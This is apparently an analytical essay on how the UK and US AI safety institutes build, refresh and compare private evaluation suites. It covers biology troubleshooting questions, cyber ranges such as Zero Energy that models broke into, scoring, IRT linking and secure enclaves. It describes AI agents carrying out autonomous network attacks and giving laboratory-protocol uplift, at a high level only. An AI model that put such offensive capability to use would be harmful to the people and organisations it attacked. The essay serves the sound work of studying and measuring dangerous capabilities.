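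It is also harder to verify that a language model is running properly. A face recognition program should give identical output on NIST's machines and the developer's, while a language model's answers often vary from run to run. CAISI could check its copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro only by reproducing a published score. An agent's result also depends on its scaffold, tools and budget, so the tester has to choose many settings that a face recognition test doesn't involve. Banning network access doesn't affect a face recognition program, but it can make an agent look weaker than it is.

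Hidden photographs are also easier to replace than hidden agent tasks. Border agencies take photographs in the course of their work, but someone has to invent and check each agent task. Even GSM1k's school mathematics problems cost about $150 each. A suite of a few dozen agent tasks is therefore more expensive to renew than NIST's image sets, and its small size makes it more vulnerable to lucky scores.

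Limits on submissions would be easier to adopt. Government institutes usually decide when to test a model and do not run leaderboards that anyone can enter, so they probably return far fewer scores than the Arena did. When they test several versions before a release, they could publish the number of versions with the final score. They could also reserve a random part of the suite for the version that the company releases. Neither step requires publishing any tasks.

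Stricter scoring could also carry over. An agent that solves a task in nine out of ten attempts would almost certainly pass if it needed only one success in five attempts, but it would pass only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if it needed five successes in a row. If it needed seven in a row, it would fail more often than not. The stricter rule helps testers tell reliable agents from erratic ones, though not rank agents that succeed every time.

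## The UK's private suites: replacing tests that models have mastered

Since 2023 the UK's AISI has had to replace or extend its tests because models kept mastering them. It moved from written questions to laboratory procedures in chemistry and biology, and from short exercises to simulated company networks in cybersecurity. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest of these networks in every completed run.

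### Chemistry and biology

AISI tested several publicly available models in April 2024 and, according to its *Fourth progress report*, published the results the next month in its first technical blog post. AISI (2024) reported that the models answered more than 600 private, expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* lists the subjects as basic and advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of biology.

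For the human baseline, AISI graded answers from experts who had web search and up to an hour. The experts could look up published facts, so the comparison did not simply reward the models for remembering more. If the hour applied to each question, one set of expert answers to 600 questions could take 600 hours of skilled work, or 15 working weeks.

By December 2025 AISI had two private suites, Chemistry QA and Biology QA, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the suites cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first beat the experts in biology at the beginning of 2024, before AISI had published its first technical results.

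AISI reports the models' scores relative to the experts'. In 2025 the best biology score was about 60% higher than the experts' 38%, or roughly 61% of the available marks. In 2022 models had scored about 40% below the experts, or 23%. The biology suite was therefore not saturated in December 2025, although models had outperformed the experts for almost two years. AISI could still distinguish a model scoring 55% from one scoring 65%, because with 280 questions the standard error of the difference is about four points. But it could no longer use the suite to detect that a model was approaching expert level, which had been the suite's most useful function.

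Much of the science behind these questions is public, so secrecy cannot prevent derivative contamination, in which a model has trained on a question's source material. Part of the rise since 2022 may therefore come from newer models having trained on more of the literature. This matters less for judging misuse than in most tests, because someone seeking dangerous help can use a recalled answer as well as a reasoned one. It matters more if AISI treats a high score on experiment design as evidence that a model could plan an unpublished procedure.

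### Protocols and laboratory help

Some of the questions concern troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has gone wrong. A model first beat the experts on these in mid-2024, and by December 2025 every leading model AISI tested did so. The best scores were about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. These questions therefore leave much less room for improvement than the full biology suite does.

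AISI also wrote troubleshooting questions that include pictures, such as a photograph of a petri dish, because a novice in a laboratory may not know how to describe the problem. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three of these tasks. Models gave much worse advice than the experts until mid-2025, when one first outperformed them. Adding pictures thus gave AISI about another year before models passed the human baseline.

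In its long-form tasks, AISI asks a model to write a protocol, the complete step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. An automated judge built from language models marks the protocol out of 10, and a mark below 5 means it lacks at least one essential component. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI checked some of these protocols in a laboratory, so the result does not depend entirely on language models marking other language models' work.

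AISI also measured how much models help people. Non-experts who used leading models to write virology protocols had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean 54% of the model group did. A study like this comes closer to measuring the real risk than a model's own score does, but AISI has to recruit people for it, whereas it can rerun a question suite in hours.

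Models still had trouble with some biology tasks at the end of 2025. In one test, an agent with web search and other software had to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in the laboratory. The first stage was to retrieve the parts from an online database. AISI told the agent which entries to fetch in an easier version of this stage, and left the agent to identify them in a harder one. Agents could increasingly do the harder version, but they often failed to join the parts in the right order. In October 2026 AISI reported on another test, in which coding agents tried to rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information.

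### Capture-the-flag exercises

AISI's cyber team largely skipped written questions. Ghanem (2025) explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute often has only a short time with a model before release and needs tests that a computer can mark. Capture-the-flag exercises are easy to mark this way because the program only has to check whether the agent found the secret string.

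The team commissioned its first exercises before it began adapting public ones. A commissioned exercise can match a risk that AISI cares about, and nobody has posted the solution. Public exercises have solutions online, but hundreds of people may have attempted them, and their results give the tester a human baseline. AISI had to find people to solve the commissioned exercises to get one. Ghanem said in early 2025 that the team was putting its effort into these baselines rather than into further trials of, for example, AI-written phishing messages.

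AISI reported that in the April 2024 tests, several models solved simple challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with harder ones. AISI later sorted its exercises into four levels by the experience a person would need. In late 2023, models solved fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks, which require roughly one to three years of cybersecurity experience. By late 2025, the best models solved half of them on average, and one model had solved an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years of experience.

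In spring 2026 the suite had 95 tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February. The expert tasks still separated some models:

| Model | Average pass rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
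| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, such as five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If there were 105 attempts, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times, a difference too small to rank them. The gap between these two models and the other two is much clearer.

By July the suite had 96 tasks, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used only 70 of them, so that it could compare new models with old ones. Of the 70, 18 are for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 are at apprentice level, 19 are at the next level and 8 are at expert level. AISI therefore has the fewest tasks for long-term comparisons at expert level, where strong models still differ.

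AISI also gives each task a length, the time a human expert would need. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results to calculate a time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed at a given rate, such as 80%. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task was 12 hours and only six were eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

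AISI concluded that some of the latest models had reached the limit of what the suite could measure, but GPT-5.5 still failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks. A task that takes a person a long time may be mostly routine work, while a short task may depend on one difficult idea. The suite could therefore no longer measure how long a task these models could complete, though it was still somewhat useful for measuring how difficult a task they could handle.

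### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Ghanem listed several differences between capture-the-flag exercises and real attacks. Most exercises involve only Linux, although company networks also contain Windows machines. They consist of a handful of programs that can all reach one another, so an agent has little to explore and few dead ends to back out of. They also rarely include monitoring, and Ghanem would probably test an agent's ability to avoid detection first.

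AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. Its designers planned each range as a whole, rather than generating it automatically from a stock of common weaknesses, so that a document on one machine could contain a believable clue to another part of the network. Ready-made ranges were mostly for training people or testing older kinds of AI. Ghanem suspected that good ranges were rare because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

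AISI had help from a security company, SpecterOps, whose sales page *Cyber Ranges for AI* carries the institute's thanks for designing and building the ranges used in its study of multi-step attacks. AISI says it tested seven models on two custom-built ranges in that study.

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten runs cost less than $1,000, so the main expense of such a test is building it.

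In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview and published these results in May:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
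| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

No model had previously solved the other range, Cooling Tower. AISI stressed that Mythos Preview had made this progress without the release of a new model, so a result can go out of date between one version and the next.

Ten runs are too few for precise comparisons. The rise from 3 to 6 successes is only about 1.4 standard errors, and GPT-5.5's change from 2 to 3 could easily be luck. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because a model does not complete a long attack by luck.

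AISI described both networks as small and undefended, and the agent started with access to the network. In the same post, AISI announced harder tests, including new ranges, improvements to the existing ones and active defences. The older ranges were still of some use for testing weaker models. In July, AISI used The Last Ones to compare open-weight models, none of which finished it.

### Zero Energy

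Zero Energy is the hardest of the new ranges. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

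The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed parts, for corporate, management and research systems. The protections include a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI tells it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gives it no further guidance.

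AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models had succeeded the first time the institute tested them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," he wrote.

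Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this reliably. If its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of such a streak would be less than 5%. The range cannot rank the two Astra models by success rate, because neither failed a completed run, but GPT-6 Astra typically took almost three times as long and cost about two and a half times as much. GPT-6 Astra's figure covers only completed runs, so leaving out any that stopped early could make it look slightly better than it is.

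The models also behaved in ways that AISI had not seen from earlier models on its previous ranges. According to the technical report that Zorz quotes, they formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability.

AISI listed many caveats. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. The network's machines had automatic protection, but there were no security staff, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections because it did not work well inside a simulated network, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

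The network also differed from most real ones because it was small, ran entirely on the company's own machines and had no real users or old systems. Some of these differences may have made the task harder, because old systems and careless users give attackers more opportunities. The objective was narrow, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It noted that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

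The most awkward caveat is that the range's router was misconfigured. This let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world, so they could skip part of the challenge AISI had planned. The range was still hard if GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network, because that model failed every attempt. But the results don't show how often the Astra models would have succeeded on the network as designed. AISI could correct the router and repeat all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra for about $2,000 at the median cost.

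The mistake remained in the range despite five months of work and a review by the national cyber agency. Outsiders could not have caught it beforehand because the range was private. A single error in a range can affect every run, whereas a mislabelled photograph in NIST's face tests changes one result among many thousands.

### Ways to refresh a suite

The simplest remedy is to write harder tasks of the same kind. AISI can give the agent less information, as in the harder plasmid test, or set problems that call for more experience. This becomes difficult once models outperform the people who write and check the tasks. Experts scored only 38% on AISI's biology questions, so if the questions were much harder, there might be nobody who could provide a baseline or notice a faulty answer key. In November 2024 AISI offered people outside the institute a bounty for new tests of dangerous abilities.

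Longer tasks test whether a model can sustain a plan over many steps. They are also slow to run, which is a problem when a company gives AISI only a few days with a model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. Twelve runs with a median length of more than 15 hours could fit into four days only if several ran at once, each presumably on its own copy of the network.

Adding defences makes a test more realistic as well as harder. In Zero Energy, AISI strengthened the network, but nobody responded to the attack, so being noticed did little to hinder the models. With active defenders on the range, testers could count how often an agent triggers an alarm or gets shut out, but the result would also depend on the quality of the defence. If AISI used another AI model as the defender, it would have to keep that model the same to tell whether attackers had improved.

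In a range without a planted solution, an agent cannot assume that the designers left a weakness to find. There is also no answer key to leak or misplace. But testers do not know whether a solution exists. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, it could not have known whether the model was too weak or the network was impossible to break into. Cheating is also harder to define, because models may take any route that works, including one that exists only because of a mistake.

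A range like this loses some of its secrecy the first time a model succeeds on it. If AISI reached the Astra models through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI received a step-by-step record of 23 successful attacks on Zero Energy. AISI can change the network before using the range again, but the new results would not be strictly comparable with the old ones.

Testers can also get more information from an existing task by scoring its steps. Early capture-the-flag results were all or nothing, and Ghanem described how AISI added checkpoints to show how far an agent had got. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 would both have had a plain pass rate of zero, but AISI could see that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck.

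Step counts can understate a model's ability because the steps come in a fixed order. A model that fails at step 12 never gets to try step 13, even if it could do steps 13 to 32 easily. AISI also points out that a model may stall because it lacks security skill or because it loses track of a long plan. On an earlier range with nine flags, described in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI addressed the ordering problem by testing the flags separately. In late 2025, models increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but rarely found the other two.

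Finer scoring helps most while models cannot yet complete the whole task. Once they complete every step, only measures such as time, cost and reliability can distinguish them, as with the two Astra models. Scoring by steps is harder when there is no planted solution, since different agents may take different routes. A tester can still record milestones, such as the first time an agent gains control of a protected machine.

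AISI also keeps an old suite in use by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons. AISI says that without this limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over the years, but those results understate what an attacker with more money could do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that no model solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million, AISI would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

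### How long a new suite lasts

The time horizons allow a rough estimate of how long a suite will stay useful. Suppose its longest task takes a person *L* hours, the best models can now manage tasks of *h* hours, and this length doubles every *D* months. Models will reach the longest task after

*T* = *D* × log₂(*L*/*h*) months.

If a suite's longest task is eight times longer than the tasks models can now complete, the length they can manage must double three times to reach it. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, so models would reach the longest task in 24 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024, which shortens the wait to about 14 months.

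| Longest task, relative to what models manage now | Life if *D* is 8 months | Life if *D* is 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 8 months | 5 months |
| 4 times as long | 16 months | 9 months |
| 8 times as long | 24 months | 14 months |
| 16 times as long | 32 months | 19 months |
| 32 times as long | 40 months | 24 months |

AISI's newer estimate does not depend heavily on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months, in which case the suite would last 12 to 15 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did considerably better than the 4.7-month trend predicted, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The 14-month estimate is therefore more likely to be too long than too short.

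AISI's own suite lasted much less time than the formula would have predicted. With the 2.5-million-token limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. The longest task, at 12 hours, was 45 times as long, which is about 5.5 doublings, or 26 months at the faster rate. Mythos Preview solved all the longest tasks about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. This comparison exaggerates the speed of progress because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at cyber tasks. But even if the best model at the time could manage tasks twice as long, the formula would have predicted 21 months.

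Existing models may also become able to manage longer tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved agent needed about 13% as many tokens as a basic one to reach a 25% success rate. A larger budget has a similar effect. In July 2026 AISI found that fixed budgets can hide substantial abilities in several fields, including software engineering and mathematics.

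Models also keep improving while a suite is being built, which shortens its useful life. Suppose AISI plans a range whose longest task is eight times as long as current models can manage, and the range takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did. At the faster rate, only nine of the 14 months remain when the range is ready. For the range to last a full 14 months in use, its longest task would have to be about 17 times as long as models could manage when the work began.

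Each time AISI replaces its tasks with longer ones, it gains less time relative to the effort. Every doubling in length adds only 4.7 months but doubles the time an expert needs to provide a human baseline. If models can now manage 12-hour tasks, a task eight times longer would take each expert 96 hours, or 12 working days. Fourteen months later, the next replacement would need a 768-hour task, which would take an expert 96 working days to attempt once. AISI already relies on estimates for most of its tasks and has few timed attempts at the six longest.

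## The joint UK–US test of Kimi K3: comparing results across institutes and years

On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. The assessment covered only cyber skills, and the institutes called it preliminary. CAISI (2026) gives results from one public suite and one private suite. The exact ExploitBench percentages in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

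| | ExploitBench (public), score | ExploitBench, tasks with a complete attack | The Last Ones (private), average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, average | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives agents 41 known faults in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and awards points for each stage of an attack. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, and the other nine averaged only about 15 steps.

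The institutes credit all the results jointly and do not say which one ran each test. AISI probably ran The Last Ones, which it owns, and CAISI probably ran ExploitBench, since it had used its own version of that suite earlier in the month.

The institutes ran only a few tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Moonshot had not yet published the model's parameters, and AISI planned to run its usual cyber tests once they were available. AISI may have waited partly to keep those tests secret. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot later released the parameters.

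### The unnamed American models

The institutes did not name the American models or say how many there were, as Shen (2026) also noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Readers can still conclude that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models of the time and ahead of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The security company Irregular also found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 on its own tests, described in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

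Readers can't work out how many months Kimi K3 was behind the American models, because that requires the release date of an American model with a similar score. They also can't tell whether the American models' scores were close together.

In an earlier report, on 8 July, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores for named models: 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. All are well below the unnamed group's 76.2%. If that group had been Mythos Preview, with its old score, and one other model, the other model would have needed 95.2% to bring the average to 76.2%. The group therefore probably included newer models, unless the test had changed.

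The test may have changed a little. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% in two weeks, although its published parameters stayed the same. If both scores have the 0.9-point standard error that CAISI gave for the first, the rise is about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, so the set-up or the scoring probably differed.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared Moonshot's next model, released in October, with an American model released in June. Because AISI named the American model, readers can calculate a lag of about four months. But AISI used three new ranges, so the results can't be compared directly with Kimi K3's 17 steps on The Last Ones.

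### What must match before two scores are comparable

The two scores must come from the same tasks, and a suite's name does not guarantee this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists CVE-Bench as a suite of 40 environments, of which OpenAI uses 34. CAISI's version has 15 tasks.

The scaffold must also match for scores to be comparable. Lee and Brumley tested models on ExploitBench with and without automatic messages that urged them to continue or submit their work. With the messages, GPT-5.5 reached the middle scoring tier on 22 tasks, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 tasks to 8, partly because more of its runs broke off with technical errors. A tester therefore can't correct for a different scaffold by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

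Token or turn budgets matter too, but agents with the same limit may not do the same amount of work, because some stop early. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, tested one model on about half of the ExploitBench tasks with a limit of 2,000 turns. They raised its score from 32.4% to 67.0% without raising the limit, by making it continue and changing how it summarised its earlier work.

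The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. AISI usually reports the average success rate of single attempts, while OpenAI counts some security exercises as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would score 20% by AISI's method and 93% by OpenAI's (1 − 0.8¹²).

Scoring rules can change results even when everything else is the same. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench with partial credit, but would have scored zero if only complete attacks had counted. The same change would have lowered the American average from 76% to 49%.

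Finally, the model itself must be the same. A newer version of Mythos Preview with the same name did better on The Last Ones than the earlier version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model may also have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it. Safeguards can also differ. For the Kimi assessment, the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

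However, identical settings are not always fair, because a prompt that suits one model may lead testers to underestimate another. The International Network wants testers to score all models' answers in the same way, but it allows different prompts or settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Testers then have to put similar effort into getting good results from each model, which is harder to document than a token limit.

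### Shared results and private tasks

The published record shows that the two institutes share results, software and methods, but not whether they exchange private tasks. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 used none of AISI's private suites, and AISI's July comparison of open-weight models used only its own. In the joint assessment, CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, even though the model had also attempted The Last Ones, AISI's range. CAISI's scale may therefore be unable to include results from that range, although a single long attack would be difficult to include anyway.

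The institutes can assess a model jointly without exchanging tasks, because each can run its own tests and contribute the scores. Exchanging tasks would let them check each other's results, but tasks could then leak from more places. If both institutes test several of the same models, they can instead use those models' scores to link their private suites. An institute can link its own old and new suites in the same way.

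### Linking an old suite to a new one

The link relies on anchors, which are models or tasks common to both suites. The link is necessary because item response theory does not fix the zero point of a scale. The theory's predictions depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so they stay the same if the same number is added to every ability and difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets its zero point by giving WinoGrande, an old reasoning test, a difficulty of zero.

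Suppose a tester runs models A and B on both an old suite and its replacement, and fits each suite separately.

| Model | Ability on the old scale | Ability on the new scale | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The models' abilities are lower on the new scale only because its zero point is 1.5 units higher. Adding 1.5 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale aligns it with the old one. A newer model, C, with an ability of 2 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 3.5 on the old one, even though it was never tested on the old suite. Its odds of solving any given task are about 12 times B's (e^(3.5 − 1)).

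The second model provides a check. If B had an ability of 0 on the new scale, the two differences would be 1.5 and 1.0, and the tester would have to find out why. The new suite might measure a different skill, or B might have had a better scaffold the second time. Ho and colleagues also let the unit of measurement vary between suites. The tester then needs two models to work out the conversion and a third to check it.

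Every link between suites adds some error. If each suite has 100 tasks of suitable difficulty, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is about 0.2 on each scale. The difference between a model's two estimates then has a standard error of about 0.28, or about 0.2 when averaged over two models. With two models per link, the error after four replacements of the suite is about 0.4 (0.2 × √4), enough to change the estimated odds of success by a factor of 1.5.

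GLM-5.2 appears in both sets of CAISI's ExploitBench results, so its scores can be used to compare them. Its score rose from 21.4% to 24.4%, an increase of 0.17 in log-odds. Subtracting the same amount from Kimi K3's log-odds gives a score of about 29% on the 8 July version, below Opus 4.8's 38.1%. This estimate is rough because it relies on one model and assumes that the change in the test affected both models equally.

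CAISI keeps old suites in its calculations so that it can compare models from different years. The July report lists six historical suites, including Cybench, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, alongside nine current ones. Kimi K3's cyber rating depends on a single suite, so CAISI gives it a wider margin of error. Ho and colleagues leave out any model with scores on three or fewer suites. The Decoder speculates that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude, whose safeguards block advanced attacks. If so, Kimi K3 may be weaker at these attacks than at other cyber tasks, and the rating would understate its overall cyber ability.

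AISI uses 70 short cyber tasks as anchors for long-term comparisons. It can compare new models with older ones even if the older ones are no longer available, provided it kept their results on each task. But AISI has also sent these tasks to companies more often than any others. If they leaked, new models would solve them more easily, and AISI would overestimate progress.

### When the link fails

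Companies can change or withdraw their closed models. If the maker of A and B withdraws both before the tester finishes the new suite, the tester will know A's and B's abilities on the old scale and C's on the new one, but will not be able to calculate the shift between the scales. Running C on the old suite would solve the problem, unless C can do every task in it.

A perfect score has no finite ability estimate. The fit has to match the predicted score to the actual one, but the predicted score is below 100% at any finite ability. For a suite of 100 tasks, all with difficulty 0, the estimates are as follows:

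| Tasks solved | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 90 | 2.2 |
| 99 | 4.6 |
| 100 | No finite estimate |

The tester can still set a lower limit on the model's ability. If a model solves all 100 tasks, its true success rate is probably at least 97%, which corresponds to an ability of about 3.5. Some software reports a finite ability anyway. Ho and colleagues, for example, add a penalty for large values to their calculation, so the result for a model with only perfect scores would depend on the size of that penalty.

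A score of zero causes the same problem. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded, so their success rates can't show how far apart they are. The Last Ones is more useful as a link because several models complete it in some runs but not others.

An institute can avoid a broken link by introducing the new suite while the best models still fail some of the old tasks, and running those models on both suites. Open-weight models are the safest anchors because nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies. However, they tend to be weaker than the best closed models and may fail every task in a suite built for those models. GLM-5.2, for example, completed no attack on ExploitBench, and it can link different runs of that suite only because the suite gives partial credit.

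### Common rules and a combined index

The International Network's July 2026 document is for outside testers who run existing, automatically scored tests on language models. It does not cover how to build a suite or interpret results, and it leaves agent tests mostly to other guidance, although many of its practices apply to them too. It therefore gives limited help with comparing the Kimi K3 results, because both tests were agent tests and linking suites is largely a matter of interpretation.

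To limit contamination, the document advises testers to keep questions or answers private, and it warns that training on a suite's format alone can raise scores. Its record-keeping rules are more useful for comparing results. It says testers should give each suite a version number that distinguishes a redesign from an addition or a bug fix, and record the model version, hosting company, code and settings for each run. Publishing such records with the ExploitBench scores could have explained why GLM-5.2 gained three points in two weeks.

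Outsiders can compare models across suites using published scores alone. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about 15 cyber suites into one index, using a modified version of Ho and colleagues' method. Many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally capable, but Epoch AI found that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview and others relied on suites where both models scored close to the maximum.

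On the combined index, the later version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. Combining saturated suites would not have revealed the gap, because Mythos Preview's lead over the trend came largely from harder tests, including ExploitBench and AISI's ranges.

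To combine the scores, Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks on ExploitGym, because ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60–70% of its tasks were solvable. It also mixed single-attempt scores with results from the best of several attempts, and it read some of AISI's figures off published charts. It could not include Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower, because AISI had published the number of successful runs but not the average number of steps, which it could have published without revealing any of the tasks.

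## Secure enclaves: tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

When AISI tests a closed model through the company's servers, the company sees AISI's private tasks, which AISI has reason to hide. The company also has reason to hide its model from AISI.

Bucknall and colleagues call this conflict a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Suppose a company wants to keep the information in *P*₁ private and needs the information in *R*₁, while the tester's sets are *P*₂ and *R*₂. The problem exists when

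*P*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ≠ ∅ and *P*₂ ∩ *R*₁ ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. The tester may want to examine the model's internal workings, or to have proof that the model under test is the one on sale. The company has no direct need for the tasks, but it may want to be sure that the tester stays within agreed limits, and the simplest way to check is to watch the test.

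### Promises, parameters and open models

Most outside testers send their tasks to the company and rely on a contract or a promise not to log them. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says such safeguards have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. Bucknall and colleagues are less confident, because it is unclear whether companies that offer customers "zero data retention" apply it to outside evaluations.

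A company can also break the promise unintentionally, if someone breaks into its servers. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that a security company hid decoy secrets in prompts and uncovered months of theft at three companies that run AI models for others. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to such companies, says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it dropped three of them and stopped listing 125 access points as retaining no data, some only as a precaution. The case did not involve a government test, but an institute could plant decoys in its own tasks. They would expose a thief who tried to use them, but not a company that trained on the tasks.

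A company could instead give the tester the model's parameters. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which an outside tester received a leading model's unencrypted parameters to protect a benchmark. Some evaluators get parameters for other purposes, such as studying a model's internal workings, but most of them have close ties to the company, for example as employees. NIST can run its blind tests because developers are willing to submit their software. Testers need no permission to run open-weight models, but the most capable models are not open.

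Bucknall and colleagues consider other solutions. A neutral intermediary could see both the model and the tasks, but companies would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could confirm that an audit ran correctly. But existing proposals assume that the company sees the whole audit, and Bucknall and colleagues know of no work on proving that a company isn't logging what a tester sends.

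### How an enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a server. Normally, a server's operator can read everything in its memory. In an enclave, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The operator can switch the enclave off but cannot read its contents. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* adds that the processor disables debugging tools inside the enclave, so the operator cannot use them to watch or alter a program.

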